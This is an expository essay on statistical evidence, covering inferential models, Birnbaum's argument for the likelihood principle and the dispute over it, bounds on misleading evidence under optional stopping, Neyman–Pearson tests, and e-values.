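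A method that always gives every hypothesis a possibility of 1 is valid, since it never misleads anyone, but it is uninformative. Recent work has therefore concentrated on getting as much from the data as validity allows. Raner (2026), in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*, proposes comparing valid methods by a penalty averaged over all levels of possibility. In one version, the penalty is the expected size of the set of hypotheses that remain possible at each level. Raner also cites a theorem by Martin and Williams showing that, in well-behaved problems with a lot of data, requiring validity does not reduce precision.

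Computation is also difficult, because finding the possibility of each value requires a probability over all the data that might have occurred. *An efficient Monte Carlo method for valid prior-free possibilistic statistical inference* (2025) addresses this with simulation, and *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) develops ordinary probability distributions that approximate the possibilities. *Possibilistic Inferential Models for Post-Selection Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) applies the approach to regressions in which the researcher used the same data to choose the variables.

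### When the likelihoods themselves are uncertain

Sometimes a person has a prior for H but not for its components. In *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, Halpern and Pucella describe a case in which Alice has two coins, one double-headed and one that lands heads three-quarters of the time, and Bob has a fair coin. Alice chooses one of her coins, someone tosses either that coin or Bob's, and it lands heads. The problem is to judge whether the tossed coin was Alice's.

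The obvious method, treating each of the three coins as a hypothesis, gives an unreasonable result. The weights of evidence are 4/9 for Alice's double-headed coin, 3/9 for her other coin and 2/9 for Bob's, so "Alice's coin" gets 4/9 + 3/9 = 7/9. If Alice had only the double-headed coin, the weight would be 2/3. The evidence for "Alice's coin" should not get stronger when heads goes from certain to only probable under that hypothesis.

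Suppose the prior for "Alice's coin" is 0.01. Treating 7/9 as an ordinary weight leads to a posterior of 7/205, or 3.4%. The correct posterior is 2.0% if Alice would certainly choose the double-headed coin and 1.5% if she would certainly choose the other, and any uncertainty about her choice leads to something in between. (The paper says that 7/205 would be right for one particular way of dividing the prior, but the formula it uses there is for the double-headed coin alone. In fact, no division of a prior of 0.01 gives 7/205.)

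Halpern and Pucella solve this by keeping a separate set of likelihoods for each possibility and reporting the range of results. The likelihood ratio of Alice's coin to Bob's is 2 if she chose the double-headed coin and 1.5 if she chose the other. These ratios lead to the two correct posteriors.

Keeping separate sets matters most when the uncertainties are linked. Suppose Bob also has two coins, a fair one and one that lands heads a third of the time. If he and Alice choose independently, the ratio for a head can be anywhere from 1.5 to 3. But if they agreed that he would use his fair coin if she used her double-headed one, and his other coin otherwise, the ratio is either 2 or 2.25. Splitting the hypotheses can't represent this agreement. Halpern and Pucella's more realistic example is a robot whose distance sensor came from one of two factories, so that all its readings are equally good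 or equally bad.

If Alice tosses the same coin twice and gets heads and then tails, the ratio is 0 if the coin is double-headed and 0.75 if it isn't, so the tosses favour Bob's coin either way. If she could have switched coins between tosses, the ratio could be as high as 1.

### The hypothesis nobody listed

In all these cases we could at least name the components. The catch-all "none of these" includes hypotheses that nobody has thought of, so we can't average over them. Taking the best-fitting component doesn't help either, because the catch-all also includes hypotheses made to fit the observation perfectly, like Barnard's. Critics have often used such hypotheses as counterexamples to the likelihood principle. *The likelihood principle does not entail a `sure thing'* disputes that they succeed, but the best fit is useless for a catch-all either way.

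Leaving out a hypothesis can change the posterior probabilities of the others without changing how strongly the evidence favours one of them over another. After five black balls, someone who considered only "a quarter" and "half", with equal priors, would give them 88% and 12%. But the urn might also contain no white balls. If she had given this a prior of 10% and the other two 45% each, the posteriors would be 45% for "no white balls", 48% for "a quarter" and 6% for "half". In both cases, the draws favour "a quarter" over "half" by 7.6 to 1.

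We can also put a limit on how much better an unlisted hypothesis could fit. No likelihood is higher than 1, so no hypothesis can beat "a quarter" by more than 1,024 to 243, or about 4.2 to 1, and "no white balls" reaches that limit. If a coin lands heads ten times, no hypothesis can fit better than "the coin is double-headed". For long and varied records, such as the results of Royall's trial, the limit is too high to be useful, and the likelihoods of the listed hypotheses don't show whether a plausible rival comes close to it.

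## Whether the way the data were collected is part of the evidence

P-values, like Martin's possibilities, take into account results that did not happen. The probabilities of those results depend on the investigator's plan for collecting the data, so two people with identical data but different plans can get different p-values. Likelihoods depend only on the probability of what the investigator observed.

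### Nine heads and three tails

Suppose someone tosses a coin, gets nine heads and three tails, and wants to know whether the coin is fair or favours heads. The last toss was a tail. She may have planned to toss the coin 12 times, or to keep tossing until the third tail, which came on the twelfth toss.

If the coin's chance of heads is t, her exact sequence has a probability of t^9 × (1 − t)^3 under either plan. If she recorded only the totals, we have to count the sequences that give those totals. With 12 planned tosses, 220 sequences contain nine heads and three tails. If she stops at the third tail, only 55 do, because the last toss has to be a tail. The likelihood under the first plan is four times the likelihood under the second for every value of t, so the likelihood ratios are the same. Under both plans, a chance of heads of 0.75 has 4.8 times the likelihood of 0.5.

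The p-values for a fair coin differ because each is the probability of a result at least this favourable to heads, and the two plans allow different results. With 12 planned tosses, such a result is nine or more heads, which has a probability of (220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4,096, or 0.073. If tossing stops at the third tail, that tail must come on the 12th toss or later. This happens when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, which has a probability of (1 + 11 + 55)/2,048, or 0.033. The same 12 tosses are therefore significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

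| | Toss 12 times | Toss until the third tail |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood function | 220 × t^9 × (1 − t)^3 | 55 × t^9 × (1 − t)^3 |
| Likelihood ratio of 0.75 to 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| One-sided p-value for a fair coin | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| Lower 95% confidence limit for t | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Probability of heads on the next toss, from Jeffreys's prior | 0.731 | 0.760 |

Helland, Hjort and Taraldsen (2026), in *Philosophical Foundations of Statistics*, mention the same conflict for confidence intervals. In this example, only the confidence limit for the third-tail plan excludes a fair coin. The values in the last row differ because Jeffreys's prior depends on the experiment. A prior for t that does not depend on the plan gives the same posterior under both plans, because the likelihood functions are proportional.

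Under the likelihood principle, the two results are equivalent evidence about the coin, because all the evidence a result provides about the hypotheses is in its likelihood function. The law of likelihood gives a way to compare two hypotheses, and the principle adds that nothing outside the likelihood function matters, including the plan for collecting the data. Mayo (2014) points out in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* that the principle applies only to someone who already accepts the statistical model. The investigator can therefore still look at the order of the tosses to check whether they were independent.

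### What the investigator intended

One traditional argument for ignoring the plan, which the statistician Leonard Savage heard from George Barnard, is that the plan is in the investigator's head, where the people judging the experiment can't see it. In *Counting Experiments*, Livengood examines this argument with an imaginary poll. He and his colleague Sally question voters together and write the answers on one clipboard. Sally plans to stop after 50 voters, and he plans to stop at the nineteenth supporter of the liberal candidate. The fiftieth voter is the nineteenth supporter, so they both stop. In a test of whether half the voters support the candidate, her p-value is 0.0595 and his is 0.0427.

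It seems absurd that his data should be better evidence than hers, but Livengood thinks this argument is weaker than it looks, because intentions may help determine which experiment took place, much as a sculptor's intentions help make a piece of stone a statue. Sally and the other experimenter may have performed two experiments at once, hers limited to 50 voters and his to 19 supporters. This blocks one argument for the likelihood principle, but Livengood concedes that two different experiments can still provide equivalent evidence.

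A better reason to care about the plan is that an investigator can choose one that is bound to produce a particular result. In an example that Mayo discusses, a researcher measures a quantity whose true mean is zero, and keeps measuring until the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual mark of significance at the 5% level. She will get there sooner or later with probability 1. If she stops at the 169th measurement, her likelihood function is the same as that of someone who planned 169 measurements from the start, so the likelihood principle treats their results as equivalent. David Cox thought this example was enough to refute the principle. James Berger and Robert Wolpert, who wrote a well-known defence of it, blame the p-value instead. (It is much harder to force a large likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses chosen in advance.)

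### Birnbaum's argument

In a 1962 paper, Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two principles that most frequentists already accepted, so they seemed committed to accepting it too.

Under the sufficiency principle, two results of the same experiment are equivalent evidence if they have the same sufficient summary. A summary is sufficient if, once we know it, the remaining details of the data have the same probability under every hypothesis. For example, with 12 planned tosses of a coin, the number of heads is a sufficient summary, so we can ignore the order of the heads and tails. Given nine heads, each of the 220 possible sequences has a probability of 1/220 whatever the coin's bias.

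Under the conditionality principle, the result of a randomly chosen experiment is equivalent evidence to the same result from that experiment performed on its own. In an example that goes back to Cox, a fair coin decides which of two instruments will measure a quantity. One has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 1,000. Suppose the reading is 2.5 and the hypothesis is that the true value is zero. The one-sided p-value is 0.006 if the reading came from the precise instrument and 0.499 if it came from the other. Averaging over the coin toss would give 0.25 in both cases, which makes the precise reading look like much weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it is and the imprecise one look like stronger evidence. It seems obvious that the right figure is the one for the instrument that took the reading.

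Now suppose that another fair coin, the selector, decides between the two plans for the 12 tosses. Birnbaum's argument then goes like this:

1. By conditionality, nine heads and three tails after the selector chose "toss 12 times" are equivalent to the same result from someone who simply planned 12 tosses.
2. By conditionality again, nine heads and three tails after the selector chose "toss until the third tail" are equivalent to the same result from someone who simply planned to stop there.
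3. In the combined experiment, this result has a probability of 110 × t^9 × (1 − t)^3 with the 12-toss plan and 27.5 × t^9 × (1 − t)^3 with the other. Someone who learns only that there were nine heads and three tails should therefore give the 12-toss plan a probability of 110/137.5 = 0.8, whatever t is. The selector's choice is an uninformative detail, so by sufficiency the two results in the combined experiment are equivalent.
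4. Joining these equivalences together, the result of 12 planned tosses is equivalent to the result of stopping at the third tail.

The argument works for any two results with proportional likelihood functions. If one function is c times the other, the 0.8 becomes c/(1 + c), which is the same under every hypothesis. So anyone who accepts sufficiency and conditionality must accept the likelihood principle, even when no selector coin was actually tossed.

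Three ways of reporting the result of the combined experiment show what is at stake.

| What the investigator reports | If the selector chose 12 tosses | If it chose the third tail | Obeys sufficiency? | Obeys conditionality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The p-value for the plan she used | 0.073 | 0.033 | No | Yes |
| The p-value averaged over both plans | 0.053 | 0.053 | Yes | No |
| The likelihood ratio of 0.75 to 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 | Yes | Yes |

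### The dispute over the proof

Mayo argues that a frequentist can accept both principles and still reject the likelihood principle. She takes conditionality to mean that an investigator should use only the probabilities of the experiment that took place, so someone who knows which plan the selector chose should report 0.073 or 0.033. On her account, sufficiency requires the two results to get the same answer only when the investigator averages over both plans, in which case both get 0.053. But conditionality rules out that averaging. Mayo concludes that Birnbaum's argument either requires two incompatible analyses of the same data or assumes its conclusion.

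Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, replies that Birnbaum's conditionality principle states that two results have the same evidential meaning, and does not instruct anyone to favour one analysis over the other. Dawid agrees that the likelihood principle does not follow from Mayo's version, but thinks this has no bearing on Birnbaum's theorem. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, trace the disagreement to the difference between the output of a statistical method and the conclusion a person draws. Mayo applies sufficiency to the output and conditionality to the conclusion. The proof works if both principles apply to the conclusion, or if both apply to the output.

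These replies are right on Birnbaum's own definitions, but Mayo has identified something that frequentists can reasonably reject. Agreeing with Cox about the two instruments commits them only to using the probabilities for the instrument that was used. It does not obviously commit them to treating the selector's choice as an uninformative detail, because on their view that choice determines which probabilities are relevant.

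The statistician James Durbin had proposed a restriction to the same effect in 1970. He would let people condition only on features of the data that are kept in the shortest sufficient summary. That summary leaves out the selector's choice, so the proof fails. Dawid accepts that this is logically sound, "although it reeks of adhockery".

Evans (2013) raises a different objection in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*. He treats each principle as a list of pairs of results that count as equivalent. The pair "12 planned tosses" and "stop at the third tail" is on neither list, and only a chain of other pairs connects them. A chain can connect two things that are not directly related. For example, 2 and 6 share a factor above 1, and so do 6 and 3, but 2 and 3 do not. Following such chains would make every whole number above 1 related to every other, because any two of them share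 factors with their product. Evans concludes that Birnbaum needed a further premise, that people who accept both lists must also accept every chain built from them.

Evans also shows that conditionality implies the likelihood principle without sufficiency, provided people may condition on any feature of the data that has the same probabilities under every hypothesis. He thinks this shows that conditionality is flawed.

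| | Row 1, column 1 | Row 1, column 2 | Row 2, column 1 | Row 2, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under a | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Probability under b | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

Row 1 has a probability of 1/3 under both hypotheses, and column 1 has a probability of 1/2 under both, so the investigator may condition on either. Suppose the result is row 1, column 1, which favours a by 2 to 1, and she always picks the hypothesis with the higher likelihood. Among results in row 1, she picks correctly 1/2 of the time if a is true and 3/4 of the time if b is true. Among results in column 1, the figures are 1/3 and 5/6. For a frequentist, these are different degrees of reliability, and she has no basis for choosing which to report. Yet if each conditional analysis is equivalent to the original experiment, the two must be equivalent to each other.

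Peña and Berger answer that equivalence of evidence is transitive, unlike having a common factor. If each result has one definite evidential meaning, two results that both have the same meaning as a third must have the same meaning as each other. Anyone who rejects the chain would have to accept every step and still reject the conclusion. They agree that the rows and columns are awkward for frequentists, but they see such unexpected equivalences as the reason the theorem matters. They also point out that sufficiency is not redundant if conditionality covers only experiments chosen by a fair coin, as in Birnbaum's argument.

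### A computer-checked version

*Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) settles the mathematical part of this dispute for experiments with finitely many outcomes and hypotheses. Its proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and include counterparts of all ten numbered results in Evans's paper.

Their theorems are about procedures, meaning rules that attach an output such as an estimate, a p-value or a posterior probability to a result. They prove that a procedure that gives the same output for any two results linked by conditionality must also give the same output for any two results with proportional likelihood functions. Four conditionality steps are always enough to link two such results. The proof places each result in a larger imaginary experiment with two features to condition on. Conditioning on one feature gives back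 the original experiment, and conditioning on the other gives a simple two-outcome experiment that is the same for both results. The proof uses the broad form of conditionality, which also covers Evans's rows and columns.

Sufficiency is a weaker requirement. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota prove that a standard p-value based on likelihood ratios always obeys it but can break conditionality. In their example, an outcome of one experiment has a probability of 0.1 under a and 0.2 under b, and an outcome of another has a probability of 0.2 under a and 0.4 under b. The likelihoods are proportional, but the p-values for a are 0.1 and 0.2.

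The computer check does not settle whether conditionality should require equal outputs. Some statisticians think that conditioning improves an analysis, so the relation holds in only one direction. The chain would then break, because it needs both directions to get from one plan to the combined experiment and from there to the other plan.

### Hypotheses or distributions

Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, sets the proof aside and argues that the principle rests on a misreading of the likelihood function. In his view, it is a function of probability distributions over outcomes, and t is only a label for them. The distributions for 12 planned tosses cover 0 to 12 heads, while those for the other plan cover any number of heads before the third tail. The two families have no distribution in common, so their likelihood functions have different domains and cannot be proportional. They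 look proportional only because both families use the label t. The principle would then apply only to results of the same experiment, where it is uncontroversial. Vos compares the stronger version to a law that treats 50 Canadian dollars as equal to 50 US dollars because the number is the same.

He supports this with a measure that takes the whole distribution into account. For the coin, it is the number of standard deviations between the result and the average for a fair coin. Nine heads are 1.73 standard deviations above the average if the coin is tossed 12 times, but 2.45 above the average if it is tossed until the third tail.

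Vos establishes that the likelihood principle needs an assumption that the mathematics of likelihood does not supply, which he suggests calling the "parameter principle": hypotheses with the same t in two experiments are the same hypothesis. The assumption is easy to defend for the coin, because its chance of heads is a property of the coin and does not change with the investigator's plans, whereas a Canadian dollar and a US dollar are different amounts of money. The standard deviations differ because the two plans make different unobserved results possible, and whether those results matter is the original dispute. Vos's objection is much stronger where an unknown quantity means something different in each experiment. Helland and colleagues likewise report a view that the likelihood principle is less controversial when applied within a fixed context.

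### Evidence and methods

Accepting Birnbaum's theorem does not require giving up p-values. Gandenberger, in *Evidential Meaning and Methods of Inference*, separates two claims that people often confuse. The evidential likelihood principle is that the evidence a result provides about the hypotheses depends only on its likelihood function. The methodological likelihood principle is that nobody should use a method that can lead to different conclusions from results with the same likelihood function, unless the priors or the losses differ. Gandenberger considers Birnbaum's proof valid and its premises compelling, but it proves only the evidential principle.

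The proof counts against using frequentist methods only if we add a rule that methods must never treat equivalent evidence differently. Gandenberger thinks this rule is justified only if following it helps people reach their goals. His example is the search at the CERN laboratory for a particle called the Higgs boson. He sees no reasonable basis for choosing a prior there, and is inclined to agree with the statistician Larry Wasserman that a frequentist test is the right tool. On this view, frequentists who accept the proof must stop claiming that their methods respect equivalence of evidence, but can still claim that those methods are sometimes the best available.

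Long-run performance doesn't always favour the familiar frequentist method, though. Peña and Berger describe a factory that checks whether its parts have the correct diameter, 1, or have become too large, at 1.1. It uses whichever of two instruments is free, an old one with a standard deviation of 0.1 or a new one with a standard deviation of 0.01, and accepts false alarms in 5% of checks. (The paper gives 0.05 for the new instrument, which doesn't fit its results.) Allowing 5% false alarms with each instrument detects 63% of faults. Allowing about 10% with the old instrument and almost none with the new one detects 69%, with the same number of false alarms overall. The better rule amounts to stopping production whenever the likelihood ratio for "too large" exceeds about 2.2, whichever instrument took the reading.

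In *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications*, Gandenberger (2015) offers a new proof of the evidential principle, meant to avoid the standard objections. Livengood resists this proof in the same way he resists the argument from the investigator's intentions. Gandenberger also argues that frequentists could often obey the likelihood principle without giving up anything basic to their approach. Where they can't, he thinks breaking it may be permissible, though not mandatory, when people's prior beliefs are very indefinite. On balance, he favours wider use of Bayesian methods.

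Birnbaum instead gave up the likelihood principle. Mayo quotes his 1969 complaint that the likelihood concept gives no useful way to assess the probabilities of "erroneous interpretations", and no way to control them. In 1975 he blamed his unqualified version of conditionality, stated as an equivalence, for leading him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom". He still found the principle plausible when there are only two simple hypotheses, both chosen in advance, because an investigator can then limit how often a large likelihood ratio will favour the wrong one.

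## How often strong evidence favours a false hypothesis

A large likelihood ratio can favour the wrong hypothesis even when nobody has made a mistake. A positive result on the diagnostic test favours disease over health by 47.5 to 1, but 2% of healthy people test positive, and each of them gets strong evidence of a disease they don't have. Likelihoodists call this misleading evidence. Its frequency is limited when there are two simple hypotheses chosen in advance, the one case where Birnbaum still found the likelihood principle plausible.

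### The 1/k bound

Suppose b is true and a is a rival, both simple. The probability of an observation that favours a over b by k to 1 or more is then at most 1/k. Rohde (2014), in *Pure Likelihood Methods*, calls this the universal bound. The proof has four steps:

1. Collect all the outcomes that would favour a over b by at least k to 1.
2. For each of these outcomes, P(O|b) is at most 1/k of P(O|a), because that is how we selected them.
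3. Add up the probabilities. The total under b is at most 1/k of the total under a.
4. The total under a is a probability, so it can't be more than 1. The total under b is therefore at most 1/k.

A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, and that result favours "double-headed" over "fair" by 1,024 to 1. So no bound smaller than 1/k holds in general for the probability that evidence favours a false hypothesis by k to 1 or more. The probability is usually much lower. In Royall's trial with 17 patients, eight or more successes favour a success rate of 0.5 over 0.2 by at least 22 to 1, and seven successes favour it by less than 6 to 1. If the rate is really 0.2, a ratio of 8 or more therefore occurs in only 1.1% of trials, while the bound is 12.5%.

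The bound limits how often b leads to misleading evidence, but not the share of strong evidence that is misleading, which depends on the prior. When one person in a thousand has the disease, about 95% of positive results come from healthy people and are misleading.

### Two possible means

Royall found much lower limits for the mean of normally distributed measurements. Let d be the distance between the two possible means, in standard errors. If b is true, the probability of a ratio of at least k in favour of a is

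Φ(−d/2 − ln k / d),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Royall called this the bump function, because it rises and then falls as d increases. If the means are very close, hardly any data could favour one of them strongly. If they are far apart, data from one will almost never look like data from the other. The peak is at d = √(2 ln k), where the probability is Φ(−√(2 ln k)). For k = 8 this is about 0.021, at a distance of 2.04 standard errors, and for k = 32 it is about 0.004.

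In Mayo's temperature example, the means of 150 and 153 degrees are 3 standard errors apart. If the true mean is 150, the average of the 100 measurements favours 153 by 8 to 1 or more about 1.4% of the time.

An investigator also has to worry about weak evidence, meaning a ratio that isn't large in either direction. Rohde takes two means half a standard deviation apart. The usual formula for a test with 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference gives 25 measurements. With that many, if the difference is real, the ratio in its favour fails to reach 8 about 34% of the time. Cutting this to 20% takes 38 measurements. Birnbaum came to think that, under any plausible concept of evidence, strong evidence for a must be rare when b is true and much more common when a is true. With two fixed means, taking enough measurements will achieve both.

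### Checking after every observation

So far the investigator has looked at the ratio once, at the end. Rohde cites Robbins (1970), *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*, for a much stronger result. If b is true, the probability that the ratio in favour of a *ever* reaches k is at most 1/k, even if the investigator checks after every observation and there is no limit on the number of observations.

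The proof is nearly the same. Take every sequence of observations that ends when the ratio first reaches k. Each such sequence is at most 1/k times as probable under b as under a. No two of them can both happen, because each ends the first time the ratio reaches k. Their probabilities under a therefore add up to at most 1, and their probabilities under b to at most 1/k.

Suppose a treatment's success rate is either 1/4 or 3/4. Each success triples the likelihood ratio in favour of 3/4, and each failure divides it by three, so the ratio reaches 9 when successes outnumber failures by two. If the true rate is 1/4, the chances of this happening are as follows.

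| Patients | Ratio of at least 9 at the end | Ratio of at least 9 at some point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.106 |
| 30 | 0.0008 | 0.111 |
| No limit | approaches 0 | 1/9, or 0.111 |

An investigator who stops as soon as she likes the result can raise her chance of misleading evidence from 0.0008 to 0.111 with 30 patients. That chance can never exceed 1/9, even if she continues indefinitely. Royall's lower figures for a normal mean apply only to a fixed number of measurements, so an investigator who checks constantly can rely only on the upper bound of 1/k.

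The researcher who kept measuring until the average was 1.96 standard errors from zero was certain to get there eventually. When she stops, the mean that best fits her data has a likelihood at least 6.8 times that of zero. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* gives the same figure as the ceiling for a p-value of 0.05. This doesn't contradict Robbins's result, because the mean compared with zero is chosen to fit the data.

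### Rivals chosen after the fact

The last step of the proof relies on the probabilities under a single rival hypothesis adding up to at most 1. If the investigator picks the rival after seeing the outcome, the probabilities in the sum can come from different hypotheses, and their total can exceed 1.

Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin ten times, then picks the chance of heads that best fits the result. The largest probabilities that any coin gives to 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 heads add up to 4.66, so the probability that her pick is favoured over "fair" by a factor of k or more is at most 4.66/k. If she names ten rivals beforehand and picks the best of them afterwards, the bound is 10/k. With Barnard's hypothesis that things had to turn out as they did, each of the 1,024 possible sequences has its own rival that gives it a probability of 1. The bound is then 1,024/k, which offers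 no protection, because the rival for the observed sequence is favoured over "fair" by 1,024 to 1 every time.

How often strong evidence favours a false hypothesis therefore depends on how freely the experimenter can choose the hypothesis and when to stop measuring. For one unknown normal mean and a fixed number of measurements, comparing the best-fitting mean with the true one exactly doubles Royall's probabilities of misleading evidence, to 0.041 for a likelihood ratio of 8 and 0.008 for 32. If she can also measure for as long as she likes, the likelihood ratio favouring the best-fitting mean over the true one will eventually exceed any value she chooses.

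Mayo considers this the main problem with the law of likelihood. The law does not require anyone to name the rival beforehand, so someone can search the data for a hypothesis that beats b even when b is true. Mayo's post *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) quotes Hacking, who had by then rejected his own law, on a similar case. Given a single measurement from a normal distribution of unknown spread, the best-supported hypothesis is that there is no spread, which he called "monstrous". If we insist that the spread is at least w, the best-supported value is exactly w. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had argued in 1930 that nobody can tell a large ratio from a small one without knowing how often such values occur when the hypothesis is true.

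One of the two main likelihoodist replies is Michael Lew's argument, in *The likelihood principle does not entail a `sure thing'*, that the law compares only the possible values of an unknown quantity within one statistical model. In a model where every toss has the same chance of heads, Barnard's hypothesis isn't one of the values, so the law doesn't apply to it. When a commenter on Mayo's blog asked what prevents someone from widening the model, Lew replied that a wider model needs definite probabilities for every value, and that once it includes Barnard's hypothesis there is nothing left to compare that hypothesis with. This isn't convincing for coins, because a model in which each toss has its own chance of heads is definite and includes both the fair coin and Barnard's hypothesis. People reject that model because it is useless, and that judgement doesn't come from the likelihoods.

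Royall accepted the awkward likelihood ratios, including the one that favours a trick deck after a single card. He held that the ratio measures the evidence correctly, and that anyone who still doesn't believe the deck is rigged had a low prior probability for it. He treated how often a procedure misleads people as a separate question from measuring evidence, one that matters for deciding what to do.

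Mayo answers him in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014). Suppose a trial finds no effect overall, and the researchers search the subgroups until they find one where the treatment seems to work. The hypothesis that it works there may be quite plausible. Its likelihood ratio is the same as if they had named it before the trial, and Mayo stipulates that its prior is the same too. She thinks it deserves less credit because the researchers were so likely to find such a subgroup. Asking them to correct for this with their priors also leaves the correction to the people most attached to the hypothesis.

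If a treatment does nothing and is tested in 20 independent subgroups, each subgroup has a 2.1% chance, at the peak of Royall's bump function, of producing a likelihood ratio of at least 8 in favour of an effect. The chance that at least one subgroup does so is 34%.

A likelihoodist can answer part of this. If the researchers report only their best subgroup, the observation is that the best of 20 subgroups did this well. If the treatment does nothing, that is much more probable than one particular subgroup doing this well. Mayo's own example in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* is a letter from a stock-picking firm in which every recommended share has gone up. If the firm picked the shares after they had gone up, the letter would look the same whether or not the firm had any skill, so it is no evidence of skill.

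If the researchers report all 20 subgroups, a reader can compare the hypothesis that the treatment works in exactly one of them with the hypothesis of no effect. If the reader weights the subgroups equally, the likelihood ratio is the average of the 20 subgroup ratios. If one ratio is 8 and the other 19 average 0.5, the result is 0.875, which slightly favours no effect. But the weights are prior probabilities. Someone who has none can report the 20 ratios, but under the law of likelihood she has no reason to be more suspicious of the 8 than if she had predicted an effect in that subgroup. She can defend her report as complete, but that does not help a reader who sees only the 8.

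### Neyman and Pearson's tests

Neyman and Pearson based their theory of tests on how often tests lead to mistakes. A researcher fixes the probability of rejecting b when b is true, usually at 5%, and then looks for the test most likely to reject b when a is true. Neyman and Pearson proved that this test rejects b when the likelihood ratio of a to b is above a cut-off. The cut-off is set to give the chosen probability of false rejection, and it can be far below 1.

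Royall's example, which Rohde works through, uses 30 trials to compare two possible success rates, 1/4 and 3/4. If the rate is 1/4, the probability of 12 or more successes is 0.0507, so the best test at about the 5% level rejects 1/4 in favour of 3/4 when there are at least 12 successes. But 12 successes and 18 failures favour 1/4 over 3/4 by 3^6, or 729 to 1.

| Successes in 30 | Which rate the data favour | p-value for 1/4 | p-value for 3/4 |
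|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/4, by 729 | 0.051 | 0.00005 |
| 13 | 1/4, by 81 | 0.022 | 0.0002 |
| 14 | 1/4, by 9 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| 15 | Neither | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 3/4, by 9 | 0.0008 | 0.008 |

Fifteen successes support both rates equally, yet a 5% test rejects whichever rate the researcher calls the null hypothesis. Rohde concludes that a test's error rates do not measure the strength of the evidence in a particular result.

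Defenders of the tests can reply that Neyman and Pearson were answering a different question, namely which rule to adopt before seeing the data. This rule does what they promised. It wrongly rejects a rate of 1/4 about 5% of the time and misses a rate of 3/4 only about once in 98,000 experiments. A researcher who dislikes that balance can choose another level. Rejecting 1/4 only at 16 or more successes would reduce false rejections to 0.08% and raise misses only to 0.27%. On this defence, the 5% level was a bad choice for an experiment this large, and the theory of tests is not to blame.

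A second defence, which Mayo gives for Royall's trial with 17 patients, is that rejecting a rate means inferring that the true rate is somewhat higher, not that it equals a particular rival value. Twelve successes in 30 is a proportion of 0.4, and a rate of 0.4 has about 5 times the likelihood of 1/4. So the data are moderate evidence that the rate is above 1/4 but very poor evidence that it is 3/4. This defence is good when the rate could be anything. When 1/4 and 3/4 are the only possibilities, only the first defence works, because "above 1/4" then means 3/4.

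### E-values

The 1/k bound holds because the likelihood ratio has an average value of 1 if b is true. The average is the sum of each outcome's ratio, P(O|a)/P(O|b), multiplied by the outcome's probability, P(O|b). Each product is P(O|a), and these add up to 1. Since the ratio is never negative, it can reach k at most 1/k of the time. Otherwise those cases alone would bring the average above 1.

Since about 2020 statisticians have studied all the quantities with this property, which they call e-values. An e-value for a hypothesis is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. For a composite hypothesis, this must hold for every simple hypothesis in it. The likelihood ratio of a fixed rival to b is an e-value for b, and so is the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against b at fair odds. A large e-value is evidence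 against the hypothesis because a gambler rarely becomes rich in a fair game. The general form of Robbins's result is that the gambler's fortune ever reaches £k with a probability of at most 1/k. Chugg and colleagues trace it to Jean Ville in 1939.

The betting game shows how someone can use the data to choose the rival hypothesis and keep the guarantee. The gambler may change her strategy before each patient, using the results so far, but she can't change earlier bets. In Royall's trial, she could set the chance of the next success by the rule of succession, which starts at 1/2 and moves towards the observed proportion. After nine successes and eight failures she would have about £27.

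| Rival to a success rate of 0.2 | Ratio after nine successes in 17 | Does the 1/k bound hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, named in advance | 4 | Yes |
| 0.5, named in advance | 89 | Yes |
| Learned from the earlier patients | 27 | Yes |
| Best-fitting rate, chosen afterwards | 91 | No |
| "It had to happen", constructed afterwards | 11.6 million | No |

The drop from 91 to 27 comes from not knowing the best rival beforehand. The method also works for the composite hypothesis "20% or less". The gambler's winnings are then calculated using the best-fitting rate in that range, which is 20% itself, so the e-value is again 27. Larry Wasserman and colleagues published this method in 2020 and called it universal inference.

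An e-value can be built from an alternative hypothesis that nobody believes. Chugg and colleagues describe an experiment in which Boris Ryabko and Viktor Monarev compressed the output of random number generators with programs such as zip. If the bits were like fair coin tosses, a program could save 20 bits only about once in a million times. The number of bits saved is the base-2 logarithm of an e-value, so a saving of 20 bits is strong evidence that the bits aren't random, even though nobody would propose zip as a theory of how they arose.

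Chugg and colleagues compare e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 criteria that statisticians and philosophers of different schools have proposed for a measure of evidence. They find that no single e-value meets all the criteria, but that each criterion is at least partly met by at least one e-value. They warn against ranking the measures by how many criteria they meet, because the criteria may not carry equal weight, even for the schools that endorse them.

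E-values have their clearest advantage over p-values when one study leads to another. In one example, a trial of 50 patients has a p-value of 0.1, and the researchers' boss finds this encouraging enough to pay for 30 more patients. The usual ways to combine p-values are then invalid, since the second batch was collected only because of the first result. If each batch has an e-value, the researchers can multiply the two, and the product is still an e-value. They can also choose the significance level after seeing the data and keep a guarantee about their expected losses, which ordinary p-values don't allow.

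The price is that an e-value needs more extreme data. One divided by an e-value is always a valid p-value, but the reverse isn't true. A standard conversion divides 0.5 by the square root of the p-value, so a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2. (The paper's general formula for this conversion has the sign of the exponent reversed.)

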